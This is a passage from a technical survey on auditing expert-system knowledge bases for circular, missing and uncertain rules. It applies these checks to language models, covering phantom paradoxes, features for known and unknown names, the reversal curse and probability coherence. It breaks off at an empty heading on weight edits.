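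Some sets of justifications, such as those for the DISPLAN patient, cannot meet these requirements. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, observed that loops with an odd number of "unless" steps could make Doyle's kind of system run forever, and that detecting these loops took a lot of computation.

De Kleer's system needed no special check for ordinary circular support, because it stored a label with each belief. If "degree" and "graduate" justify only each other, both labels are empty, so neither belief holds. Adding the certificate puts {certificate} in the label of "degree" and then in the label of "graduate". When {certificate} gets back to "degree", it adds nothing new, so the process stops. KB-Reducer borrowed these labels but also handled rules with "not". It had to complete a label before negating it, which was impossible when the rules formed a loop.

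Beliefs can be consistent without having well-founded support. The two beliefs about Sam are consistent with each other, so a solver like BeliefBank's could keep both. To find beliefs with no basis, an auditor has to examine the reasons for them as well as the beliefs themselves.

### Where a language model could have loops

When a transformer computes its next token, each layer can use output only from earlier layers. If researchers filled in CHECK's table for the parts of the network, every entry would therefore run from an earlier part to a later one, as the arrows in an attribution graph do. The search for circular rules would never find any, whatever the model had learned, so an auditor would learn nothing from it.

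Nor do two facts form a loop just because each could imply the other. A model may have learned from different texts that Marie's husband is Pierre and that Pierre's wife is Marie, without either being its reason for the other. (Models also often fail to infer a relation in reverse, which the next section covers.)

Loops become possible once the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model writes that a company's accounts are reliable because its managers are honest, and a page later that the managers must be honest because the accounts are reliable. Doyle's test applies directly to this text. Unless something else supports one of the claims, no ordering of them can start from what the user supplied. Failing the test would show a fault in the written argument, though the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

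An elicited knowledge base could contain the same fault. GPTKB stores facts without reasons, so an auditor would have to ask for them separately. Suppose a model attributes a painting to Vermeer because the signature is genuine and, in another conversation, calls the signature genuine because the painting is by Vermeer. The statements are consistent and each has a justification, but neither has well-founded support.

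An expert system specifies which facts can come from outside, but nothing in a language model marks some of its statements as given. The auditor therefore has to choose a starting set, such as statements that appear in a museum's records. Nearly everything will look unsupported if the set is too small, and nothing will if it includes every confident statement from the model. The set could also be circular if it included web pages written by a language model.

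### Phantom paradoxes

An auditor might also ask a language model to judge whether a set of rules is circular or contradictory. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether models can tell these apart, using statements about one another's truth. One example is:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

Following the references never settles which statements are true, because A depends on B, B on C, and C on both A and B. Testing both possible values of A does. If A is true, then B is true and C is false, which is consistent because C includes the false claim that A is false. If A is false, then B is false and C must be true, which is a contradiction because C also includes the claim that B is true. The only solution is therefore that A and B are true and C is false.

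The main test used 56 circular sets of four to six statements, each set with one solution. The models had to say whether a given statement was true, false or undetermined, or whether the whole set was inconsistent, which was always the wrong answer. Bae also made two variations of each set. The non-circular twin replaced the references that closed the cycle with their fixed values from the solution. The constraint twin expressed the same logic as conditions on bits, with no statements about truth.

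| Model | Circular sets called inconsistent | Non-circular twins called inconsistent | Constraint twins called inconsistent | Circular sets answered correctly | Non-circular twins answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% |

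On average, the models labeled the circular sets inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than their non-circular twins, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 25.9 to 36.2. The gap was about the same when the sets described switches that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false. Every model assigned a higher probability to the text of the circular sets than to the text of their twins, so unusual wording does not explain the gap.

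Difficulty alone is also a poor explanation. The models answered only 18 percent of the constraint twins correctly, compared with 32 percent of the circular sets, but they called the twins inconsistent much less often. Bae concludes that the models treat a circular reference they cannot resolve as a sign of contradiction.

This would make the models poor checkers. Bae's full collection had 144 circular sets, of which 36 had no solution. The models called 64 percent of those 36 inconsistent, but they also called 43 percent of the 108 solvable sets inconsistent. At these rates, only about a third of the reported contradictions would be real. A checker like the one for OpenAI's Model Spec could have the same weakness wherever the rules refer to one another.

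Rewriting the sets as constraints reduced the false alarms, but the models then recognised only 16 percent of the real contradictions. Bae suggests using a solver instead of the model to check the rewritten rules for contradictions. A language model could translate a policy into formal rules, though people would still have to check the translation. CHECK's method could then find the cycles, and a solver could determine which of them have a solution.

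The results may not hold for stronger models. Bae tested four open models, none of them close to the best available in late 2026. The most accurate of the four had one of the two smallest gaps between circular and non-circular sets. Individual answers were also unstable. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, 81 answers changed, although the gap remained.

The experiment does not show that the models' stored knowledge is circular, because the statements had arbitrary names and existed only in the prompt, so the models had no earlier beliefs about them. Bae also took a direction that separates true from false arithmetic statements and tested it on the activations at the end of each question. The direction separated questions whose answer was "true" from those whose answer was "false" fairly well for the non-circular twins, but no better than chance for the circular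 sets. However, the models had yet to work out these answers and had not learned them as facts in training.

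## Missing rules and missing knowledge

An expert system can also fail to reach a conclusion because nobody wrote the rule it needs. In the notation used for conflicts, a rule is missing from a knowledge base K if

for some permitted E, K(E) contains no final conclusion

Preece and colleagues give an example in which an item can be small, medium or large. One rule gives small items a low cost and another gives large items a high cost, so the system draws no conclusion about a medium item. A checker can find this gap quickly by comparing the values in the rules with the declared list of sizes. Gaps that depend on several inputs at once take much longer to find.

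### Searching for combinations without a conclusion

The table method, which Suwa and his co-authors used on ONCOCIN, tries every combination of parameter values. If each of p parameters can take m values, there are mᵖ combinations. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its developers had already grouped the rules by drug and treatment. Grouping does not always keep tables small. Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases in which over 90 percent of the rules concluded a value for the same parameter, so nearly all of them would have gone into one table.

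COVER reduces the work by combining only inputs that existing rules or chains of rules connect. It also tries the smallest sets first, and when a set leads to no conclusion, it skips every larger set that contains it.

| Knowledge base | Parameters | Every combination | Sets that COVER generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 rules | 16, with six values each | 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹² | 1.68 × 10⁵ |
| 144 rules | 49, with three values each | 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10⁴ |

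Preece and colleagues give 1.7 × 10¹³ for the first knowledge base, but that is 6¹⁷, not 6¹⁶. A program that tested a million combinations a second would need about a month to test all 6¹⁶ and more than seven billion years to test all 3⁴⁹.

Preece and colleagues illustrate COVER's search with three rules:

- Enrolled and not HasBScDegree → Undergraduate
- not Enrolled and HasBScDegree → Staff
- HasBScDegree and Teaches → Professor

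There are eight complete combinations of the three inputs, and three of them lead to no conclusion.

| Enrolled | Has a BSc | Teaches | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | Undergraduate |
| yes | no | no | Undergraduate |
| no | yes | yes | Staff, Professor |
| no | yes | no | Staff |
| yes | yes | yes | Professor |
| yes | yes | no | none |
| no | no | yes | none |
| no | no | no | none |

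COVER starts with six single inputs, the three statements and their negations. No rule has "not Teaches" as a condition, so COVER reports that input as uncovered and skips all larger sets that include it. It then tests six pairs, skipping those that combine Enrolled with Teaches because no rule mentions both. One pair, {not Enrolled, not HasBScDegree}, rules out all three conclusions, so COVER reports it too. In total, COVER tests 12 sets, more than the eight complete combinations, so the method saves work only when there are more inputs.

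The reports are short but can be imprecise. The report {not Enrolled, not HasBScDegree} matches the last two rows of the table exactly. The report {not Teaches} matches four rows, although the system reaches a conclusion in two of them. Preece and colleagues describe all four as missing cases. The only gap among the four that the first report doesn't cover is the enrolled graduate who does not teach, and a person would have to work that out from the second report.

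COVER also avoids some false alarms by following chains of rules. Suppose everyone enrolled has a card, everyone not enrolled is an employee, and every employee has a card. A table of the rules about cards would show a gap for people who are neither enrolled nor employees. COVER does not report this gap, because the second rule implies that there are no such people.

### Gaps outside the rules and false alarms

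A checker has only the knowledge that people give it, which Preece calls a fundamental limitation. Suppose a knowledge base about drug doses has no rule about kidney disease. If someone has declared kidney function as an input, a checker can report that no rule uses it. Otherwise, nothing in the knowledge base indicates that the dose should depend on it. Preece also defines a gap more broadly, as a failure to draw a conclusion that the knowledge base should draw. A program can check for such failures only if someone supplies the expected conclusions.

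Other reported gaps are harmless. Some, like the pregnant man, disappear once someone declares the right constraint. A false alarm in DMS1, the Bell Canada system, was harder to prevent. COVER reported a missing rule for a case where the user answered "no" to a question about whether a fuse had blown and "yes" to a question about replacing it. There is no reason to ask the second question if the fuse is intact, but COVER had no information about the order of the questions.

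Preece and Shinghal also found that designers had deliberately left out cases in which the system should do nothing. They therefore put missing rules, along with circularity, among the anomalies least likely to indicate an error.

### Guesses instead of gaps

When no rule applies, an expert system gives no conclusion, so the user can see that something is missing. A language model always outputs a next token. It can write "I don't know", but only if training has made those words more probable than a guess.

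Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 whose names he had invented. He collected five answers to each question from each model, or 2,520 in all. Two were refusals and one was hedged, so at least 837 of the 840 answers about invented athletes were direct statements about people who did not exist.

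These models were small, with at most 11 billion weights. Newer commercial models decline more often, but according to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna still claimed to recognise 14 to 20 percent of invented names.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model that guesses may still have some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the models complete statements about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

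They then examined features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from the activations at the last token of each name. To find a feature for unknown names, they calculated

score = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

and chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They found a feature for known names by reversing the subtraction. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

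Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it declined to discuss without this change. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

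Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar arrangement, in which the model declines to answer by default. Features for known names suppress this default. If they activate for a name the model has little information about, it may guess.

ONCOCIN applied its default rules unless another rule had supplied a value. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Claude appears to use separate mechanisms to recognise a name and to retrieve facts about it. Claude can therefore recognise a name and suppress its default refusal without having found an answer.

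It is less clear how much models normally rely on the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature far beyond any value it had in ordinary use raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. Setting the feature to a high but natural value at the end of the name raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: −1.2 to 4.2).

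They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one, and calculated

share transferred = rise in refusals after copying / normal difference in refusals between the two kinds of question

The normal difference was 27.7 percentage points. The unknown-name feature transferred 12% of it and the known-name feature 5%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. The features still distinguished known names from unknown ones fairly well, so an auditor could use them for that, but could not assume that they determine whether the model answers.

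Using more of the activation gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a direction that separates known names from unknown ones transferred 0.89 of the difference, but removing the same signal from questions about unknown names eliminated only 0.07. Che and Li suggest that other parts of the network may have compensated, as in the ablation experiments on redundancy.

Signs that a question cannot be answered may also be present but too weak to prevent a guess. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before each model began its answer, they measured

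margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins a refusal

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but for 27 percent of them it still favoured answering. The parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured refusing, which often could not outweigh them. A small classifier that read the contributions of these parts separately made the right choice 81.4 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent for the margin alone.

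In these tests, some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or documents that lacked the necessary information. A missing rule is closer to a third case, in which the answer exists but the model's training did not supply it. A model may respond differently in that case.

### Familiar names with missing facts

A model can distinguish a real name from an invented one and still get the facts about that person wrong. In Brzezinka's experiment, activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights. But under strict grading, that model answered correctly all five times for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model did so for 19. More lenient grading raised the totals to 6 and 33. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as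 a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. Suppose a composer was born in Salzburg but worked in Vienna, and the model gives Vienna as his birthplace. The answer comes from a real association between the composer and Vienna, so the internal signals may look much like those for a correct answer. An auditor who searched only for unfamiliar names would miss this error.

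Variation between answers may be more useful here. Brzezinka measured how much the five answers to each question differed in meaning. For the famous athletes, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a correct one up to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model and the grading. It was worse than the activations at separating famous names from invented ones.

### The reversal curse

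A model may also answer a question in one direction but fail in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name before the description, and another thirty always had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers also included other facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed. They then asked new questions in each direction.

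| Order in training | Correct when the question used the same order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name when prompted with the description. More training data did not help.

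Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the child only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This test is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4's training data contained. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold personal information, although Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were much better at naming the parent than the child.

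If the prompt states that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, GPT-4 can infer that he is her son. Without that statement, it may fail to recall this when asked who her son is. An expert system can reverse every such fact with one rule, that if y is a parent of x, then x is a child of y. Without that rule it would have the same gap, but a checker could report the gap if someone had declared "child" as a final conclusion.

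*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that it persists even after training on trillions of words, because many facts are rare and may not appear in both orders. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a special kind of training example also works, even in a one-layer network.

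A model can give better answers without having learned a general rule. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that models trained on facts in both directions store the forward and reverse facts as separate entries. If so, an auditor would have to check both. Similarly, editing the fact about who Marie's husband is could leave the reversed fact unchanged.

The reversed question must also be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two parts of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" does not imply that the answer to "Who is an actor?" must be Tom Cruise.

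### Who could supply a list of expected knowledge

An auditor who searches a model for missing knowledge needs a list of the facts it should contain. The list is easiest to write when the model has a narrow use. A hospital that used a language model to answer questions about drugs could have its pharmacists list the drugs it stocks and the facts that staff need about each. With 2,000 drugs and ten facts per drug, the list would have 20,000 questions. Asking about interactions between every pair of drugs would add almost two million more. The pharmacists could shorten the list as COVER does, by including only pairs that doctors are likely to prescribe together, but they would then miss any dangerous pair they had not thought of.

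For a general chatbot, researchers often use Wikidata, as Ferrando and colleagues did. It provides names, facts and answers, but it was not written to specify what language models should know, so a fact's presence there does not mean that a particular model ought to know it. The audit would also miss any facts that Wikidata lacks. An elicited knowledge base such as GPTKB is even less suitable as the standard, because it contains only what a model has already supplied.

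Another approach is to generate the questions automatically. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly questions a model to find the point where its answers change from confident to uncertain. A stronger model writes the questions, on the assumption that it knows more than the model under test. This avoids a fixed list of questions, but it would miss subjects that appear in neither model's output and facts that the tested model is confidently wrong about.

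The auditor also has to decide what counts as a gap. A refusal is clear enough, but a wrong answer could be a guess or a false fact learned in training. A model may also give a vague answer, such as "a European city" instead of the city's name. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) examines this kind of fallback. Asking each question several times, and also in reverse where the inverse is valid, would help distinguish these cases.

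The list should also include invented names. Suppose a model labels 95 percent of the real drugs on the hospital's list as familiar. That result means much less if the model does the same for 90 percent of the names the pharmacists made up.

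## Rules and beliefs held with degrees of certainty

The checks described so far are for rules whose conclusions either follow from the inputs or do not. In many expert systems, each rule instead had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. Most checkers did not cover such systems, because the number changes what counts as a duplicate or a conflict.

### Certainty factors

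The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the system's developers. In the mid-1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan therefore introduced certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1. A positive factor raises belief in the rule's conclusion, a negative one lowers it, and a factor of 1 makes the conclusion certain. Eventually, all but about 60 of MYCIN's 500 rules had a certainty factor. *The Certainty Factor Model* calls the method the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems.

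If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as

combined factor = x + y(1 − x)

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 − x). Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8, in either order. MYCIN usually treats a condition as met only if its combined factor is above 0.2.

Preece and colleagues left certainty factors out of their definitions because of the factors' "ill-defined semantics". MYCIN's developers acknowledged that a factor could reflect statistics on a disease, the rule author's doubts about the rule, or the harm of missing a diagnosis. One rule suggested treating burned patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and left out other organisms that infect burns. *Pseudomonas* got extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A checker that compared this rule's factor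 with one taken from published statistics would be comparing different quantities.

Degrees of certainty also undermine the table method. In ONCOCIN each parameter had one definite value, so a patient matched exactly one row of a table. Suwa and colleagues noted that this would not hold in a system like MYCIN, where a parameter can have several values with different degrees of certainty and a patient can partly match several rows.

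### Duplicates, stricter rules and conflicts

If someone enters the same rule twice with a certainty factor of 0.6, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.6(1 − 0.6) = 0.84, although there is no new evidence.

A translation into probabilities shows how large this error is. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, give a formula for positive factors that is consistent with MYCIN's way of combining them:

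factor = (λ − 1) / λ

Here λ is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. A factor of 0.6 means λ is 2.5, and a factor of 0.84 means λ is 6.25, or 2.5 × 2.5. MYCIN therefore treats the copy as a second, independent piece of evidence. If the probability of a disease is 20 percent beforehand, the rule should raise it to about 38 percent, but the duplicated rule raises it to 61 percent.

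Removing the copy lowers the result from 0.84 to 0.6, so the copy is not redundant in the earlier sense. A copy can also affect which other rules run. Two rules with factors of 0.1 together give a conclusion 0.19, just below MYCIN's threshold. A copy of either rule raises this to 0.27, which is above the threshold, so rules that depend on the conclusion can use it.

An expert may deliberately add a stricter version of a rule. Suppose one rule gives *Pseudomonas* a factor of 0.3 for any serious infection, and another gives it 0.5 if the patient also has burns. Both rules apply to a burned patient with a serious infection, and their combined factor is 0.65. That is correct if the expert wanted burns to add to the general suspicion. If the expert meant 0.5 to be the total, the second rule should have a factor of (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.29. A checker can detect that one rule subsumes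 the other but cannot determine which total the expert intended.

Even preparing the rules for checking could change their meaning. COVER splits a rule of the form "if A or B, then D" into one rule for A and one for B. This is harmless when the conclusions are certain. With a certainty factor of 0.6, however, the original rule gives D a factor of 0.6 when both A and B are certain, while the two new rules together give 0.84. MYCIN's developers knew of the discrepancy, since their program also required rule writers to split such rules, but they did not think it mattered much in practice.

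Rules with opposite conclusions are not necessarily in conflict either, because one may supply evidence for a hypothesis and the other evidence against it. MYCIN at first totalled the evidence on each side and subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule with a factor of −0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, below the threshold. In about 1977 the developers adopted a new formula for factors with opposite signs:

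combined factor = (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

The same evidence now gave 0.995. The rules had not changed, so a checker would have needed both the rules and the formula to determine whether the opposing rule mattered.

EVA had a limited check for uncertain conclusions, based on declared constraints. In an example from Preece, it could report that the rules led to "risk is high" at 80 percent and "risk is low" at 90 percent. These numbers cannot both be right if they are probabilities, but they may be harmless if they are certainty factors, which measure changes in belief. Evidence that rules out a medium risk can greatly raise belief in both a high and a low one.

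*Verification of Uncertain Knowledge-Based Systems* (1996) proposed looking for anomalies in the certainty factors, for example by comparing their distribution with those of other systems. In MYCIN, the factors of uncertain rules clustered around 0.8 and 0.2. A knowledge base with a very different pattern might deserve a closer look, though an unusual factor can still be correct.

### The argument against modular rules

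In February 1976, MYCIN's developers argued by email about Victor Yu's new rules for meningitis. Yu had given many of them certainty factors between 0.05 and 0.2, so several had to succeed together before their conclusion counted. William Clancey doubted that anyone could weigh such a small piece of evidence without knowing what accompanied it. He argued that if a patient had received corticosteroids despite a condition that made them a strange choice, an expert would ask why rather than simply add up the evidence. Yu believed that a separate rule for each combination of evidence would make the knowledge base far larger.

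Ten years later, Heckerman and Horvitz turned this kind of doubt into a formal argument. They first distinguished two meanings of "modular". Rules are syntactically modular if people can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and semantically modular if doing so leaves the others valid. Rules whose conclusions are certain have both properties, unless they contradict each other. For example, the rule that parallel lines do not meet holds whatever other rules the knowledge base contains.

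An uncertain rule has to include a measure of how much its evidence changes belief in the conclusion, and that change can depend on what is already known. Suppose someone draws two balls, without replacement, from one of two urns. Urn 1 contains one white ball and two black ones, and urn 2 contains two white balls and one black one. The second ball drawn is black. If the first was also black, the urn must be urn 1. If the first was white, the second draw only raises the probability of urn 1. By the formula above, the rule "if the second ball is black, then it is urn 1" should have a factor of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

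A MYCIN rule has only one certainty factor, which is right in every case only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Putting each ball back before the next draw meets this condition with two urns, but not with three. Let urn 1 be half white and half black, urn 2 all white and urn 3 all black, each equally likely at the start. If the first ball is black, it is no evidence for or against urn 1, so the factor should be 0. But if a white ball has already ruled out urn 3, a black ball proves that the urn is urn 1, and the factor should be 1. The factor changes because "not urn 1" includes both urn 2 and urn 3, and the first draw changes how likely each is. The same problem can arise in medical diagnosis, which usually involves more than two possibilities.

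The same difficulty arises when one piece of evidence supports two hypotheses. Heckerman and Horvitz borrow a story in which Mr. Holmes learns that his burglar alarm is ringing and then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set it off. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each occur on 1 percent of days, independently, and the alarm always rings when either occurs and never otherwise. The alarm alone raises the probability of a burglary from 1 percent to just over 50 percent. Once Holmes learns of the earthquake, the probability falls back to 1 percent. The right factor for "if the alarm rings, then there was a burglary" is therefore 0.99 without the radio report and 0 with it.

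Heckerman and Horvitz concluded that uncertain rules are rarely semantically modular, because the proper strength of one rule generally changes when people add or delete others. For a checker, this means a strength that was right when the expert chose it may become wrong even if nobody changes that rule.

How much this mattered in practice is less clear. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten meningitis cases through MYCIN after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive factors were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

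| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Same organisms identified | Different organisms, same treatment | Different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Even with only two intervals, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in seven of the ten cases. Its chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can treat many organisms. MYCIN's developers accepted that the method would be less reliable if the program had to choose a single best diagnosis. The experiment left the set of rules unchanged, so it did not test the effect of adding a rule that overlaps with the others.

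### Stating the dependencies

Heckerman and Horvitz's remedy was to record the dependencies in influence diagrams, which are closely related to Bayesian networks. In both, arrows connect each event to the events that directly affect its probability, and each event has a table of probabilities. The alarm's table gives its probability for all four combinations of burglary and earthquake, so the calculation takes both causes into account.

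Such a diagram is still modular in a weaker sense, because its arrows show which probability tables a change affects, which a list of MYCIN rules did not. Suppose Holmes remembers that it is April 1, so the neighbour who phoned him about the alarm may be joking. He adds "April Fools' Day" to the diagram with an arrow to the phone call, and only the phone call's table needs new probabilities.

The disadvantage of Bayesian networks is that experts have to provide many probabilities. An event with ten yes/no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, though some methods can estimate large tables from fewer numbers. Shortliffe had helped to invent certainty factors, but he and Heckerman later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, overcome many of the older method's limitations.

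### Coherence in place of consistency

A Bayesian network with properly completed tables always gives probabilities that are consistent with each other, but a language model may not when asked how likely various claims are. BeliefBank and ConCoRD used a model's confidence to decide which yes/no answers to keep. An auditor can also check whether the probabilities themselves are consistent.

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over all possible situations could produce every one of them. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the two are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Someone who bets at those prices would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses $0.20 either way. If the probabilities added up to less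 than 1, someone who sold both tickets at those prices would be sure to lose money.

The declared constraints of an expert system can provide similar tests. At most n − 1 of the statements in a forbidden set of n can be true, so

sum of their probabilities ≤ n − 1

The earlier example gave "Pip is a penguin" 0.95 and "Pip can fly" 0.80. If penguins certainly cannot fly, these two values should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.75.

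Some failures, like conflicts along a chain of rules, involve three or more statements. Suppose a model gives a bill a 0.8 chance of passing the House, a 0.8 chance of passing the Senate, and a 0.7 chance of failing in at least one of them. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but the three statements cannot all be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 2. They add up to 2.3. Passing every test of this kind does not prove that a model is coherent, and a complete check may have to consider every combination of true and false claims.

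Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied this idea to predictions. Their program generates questions about future events, builds logically related questions from them, and asks a model for a probability for each. It then measures the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the answers. In their example, a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. At those prices, a trader could sell the model a $1 ticket on each party for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

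The main advantage of such a test is that it can be run before the events happen. Paleka and colleagues also scored forecasts against actual outcomes using the Brier score. For a yes/no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Their measures of consistency correlated with these scores. Coherence is therefore useful as an early sign of a forecaster's quality, but making a model's probabilities coherent need not make them more accurate.

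If an auditor asks for the probabilities of a claim and its negation in the same conversation, the model can subtract its first answer from 1, so the pair will look coherent even if the model would have answered differently in separate conversations. If the auditor asks separately, some of any discrepancy between the answers may be random variation, which the auditor can estimate by repeating each question.

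### Coherent but wrong

A model that gives 0.99 to "the Space Needle is in Paris", 0.01 to its negation and 0.99 to "the Space Needle is in France" is coherent but wrong. A model that gives 0.5 to every claim and its negation passes the negation test but provides no information. The test can also miss double counting. Suppose a model reads two news stories based on the same press release and treats them as independent evidence. If it raises the probability of a claim to 0.61 when it should be 0.38, and gives the negation 0.39, the two probabilities still add up to 1.

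The probability a model gives for a claim may also differ from the one its behaviour implies. A model that puts the probability at 70 percent may answer "yes" every time someone asks whether the claim is true. The two are consistent, since "yes" is the better guess each time, but the frequency of an answer is therefore a poor measure of belief.

Decisions with known costs are a better test. Suppose a model working as an agent states a 10 percent chance that someone will need a certain file. Keeping the file costs $1, and losing it would cost $100 if someone needed it. Deleting it has an expected cost of $10, so the agent should keep it. If it deletes the file while trying to minimise cost, it is acting as though the chance were below 1 percent. An auditor who checked only whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other would miss this.

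## Checking the consequences of a change

People keep changing a knowledge base long after they start using it. XCON, the expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computer orders, grew to thousands of rules, and its maintainers had to keep revising them as the company's products changed. According to Preece, developers of early systems such as XCON typically validated them by running test cases. A checker that compares every pair of rules in a 5,000-rule knowledge base makes about 12.5 million comparisons. If someone then changes one rule, only 4,999 of those pairs include it, so a checker that can identify what a change affects has far less to do.

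### Rechecking a rule base

TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct and extend MYCIN's rules, compared each new rule with a summary of the existing ones. Suwa and colleagues explain that this summary, the "rule model", showed which parameters the existing rules used to reach a given kind of conclusion. If a new rule left one of them out, TEIRESIAS proposed adding it. For example, if nearly all the rules that identify a bacterium mentioned the site of the infection and a doctor added one that didn't, TEIRESIAS would suggest a condition about the site. This check could catch an omission as soon as someone entered the rule, but it could also flag an unusual rule that was correct, and it would miss a condition that every earlier author had forgotten.

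ONCOCIN's checker could examine the whole knowledge base or only the rules affected by a recent change. The cytoxan table came from a check of only the affected rules. The rules were already grouped into tables, so the checker could go straight to the relevant one, but it still did not follow chains of rules.

EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN for building other expert systems, could also store cases with their correct conclusions. When someone reran a stored case, the program compared the new conclusions with the stored ones and explained how any differences arose. This could reveal unexpected effects of a change, but only those that appeared in the stored cases.

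KB-Reducer could in principle do better, because it recorded which rules had produced each label. Preece writes that after one full run, new knowledge should require it to recompute only the affected labels, though he gives no measurements. The five university rules in the section on conflicts show how this would work. If the university decides that only people who have paid their fees count as students, rule 1 becomes "UniversityMember and Enrolled and PaidFees → Student". This changes the label of Student, so the program must also recompute the labels of Undergraduate and GraduateStudent, because rules 2 and 3 have Student as a condition. The label of GraduateStudent changes, but the label of Undergraduate does not, because rule 4 still makes anyone who is enrolled without a degree an undergraduate. Staff does not depend on Student, so its label stays the same. The only declared conflict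 to check again is the one between Student and Staff.

The program can safely skip the rest because the rules themselves record what depends on what.

### How a weight edit works

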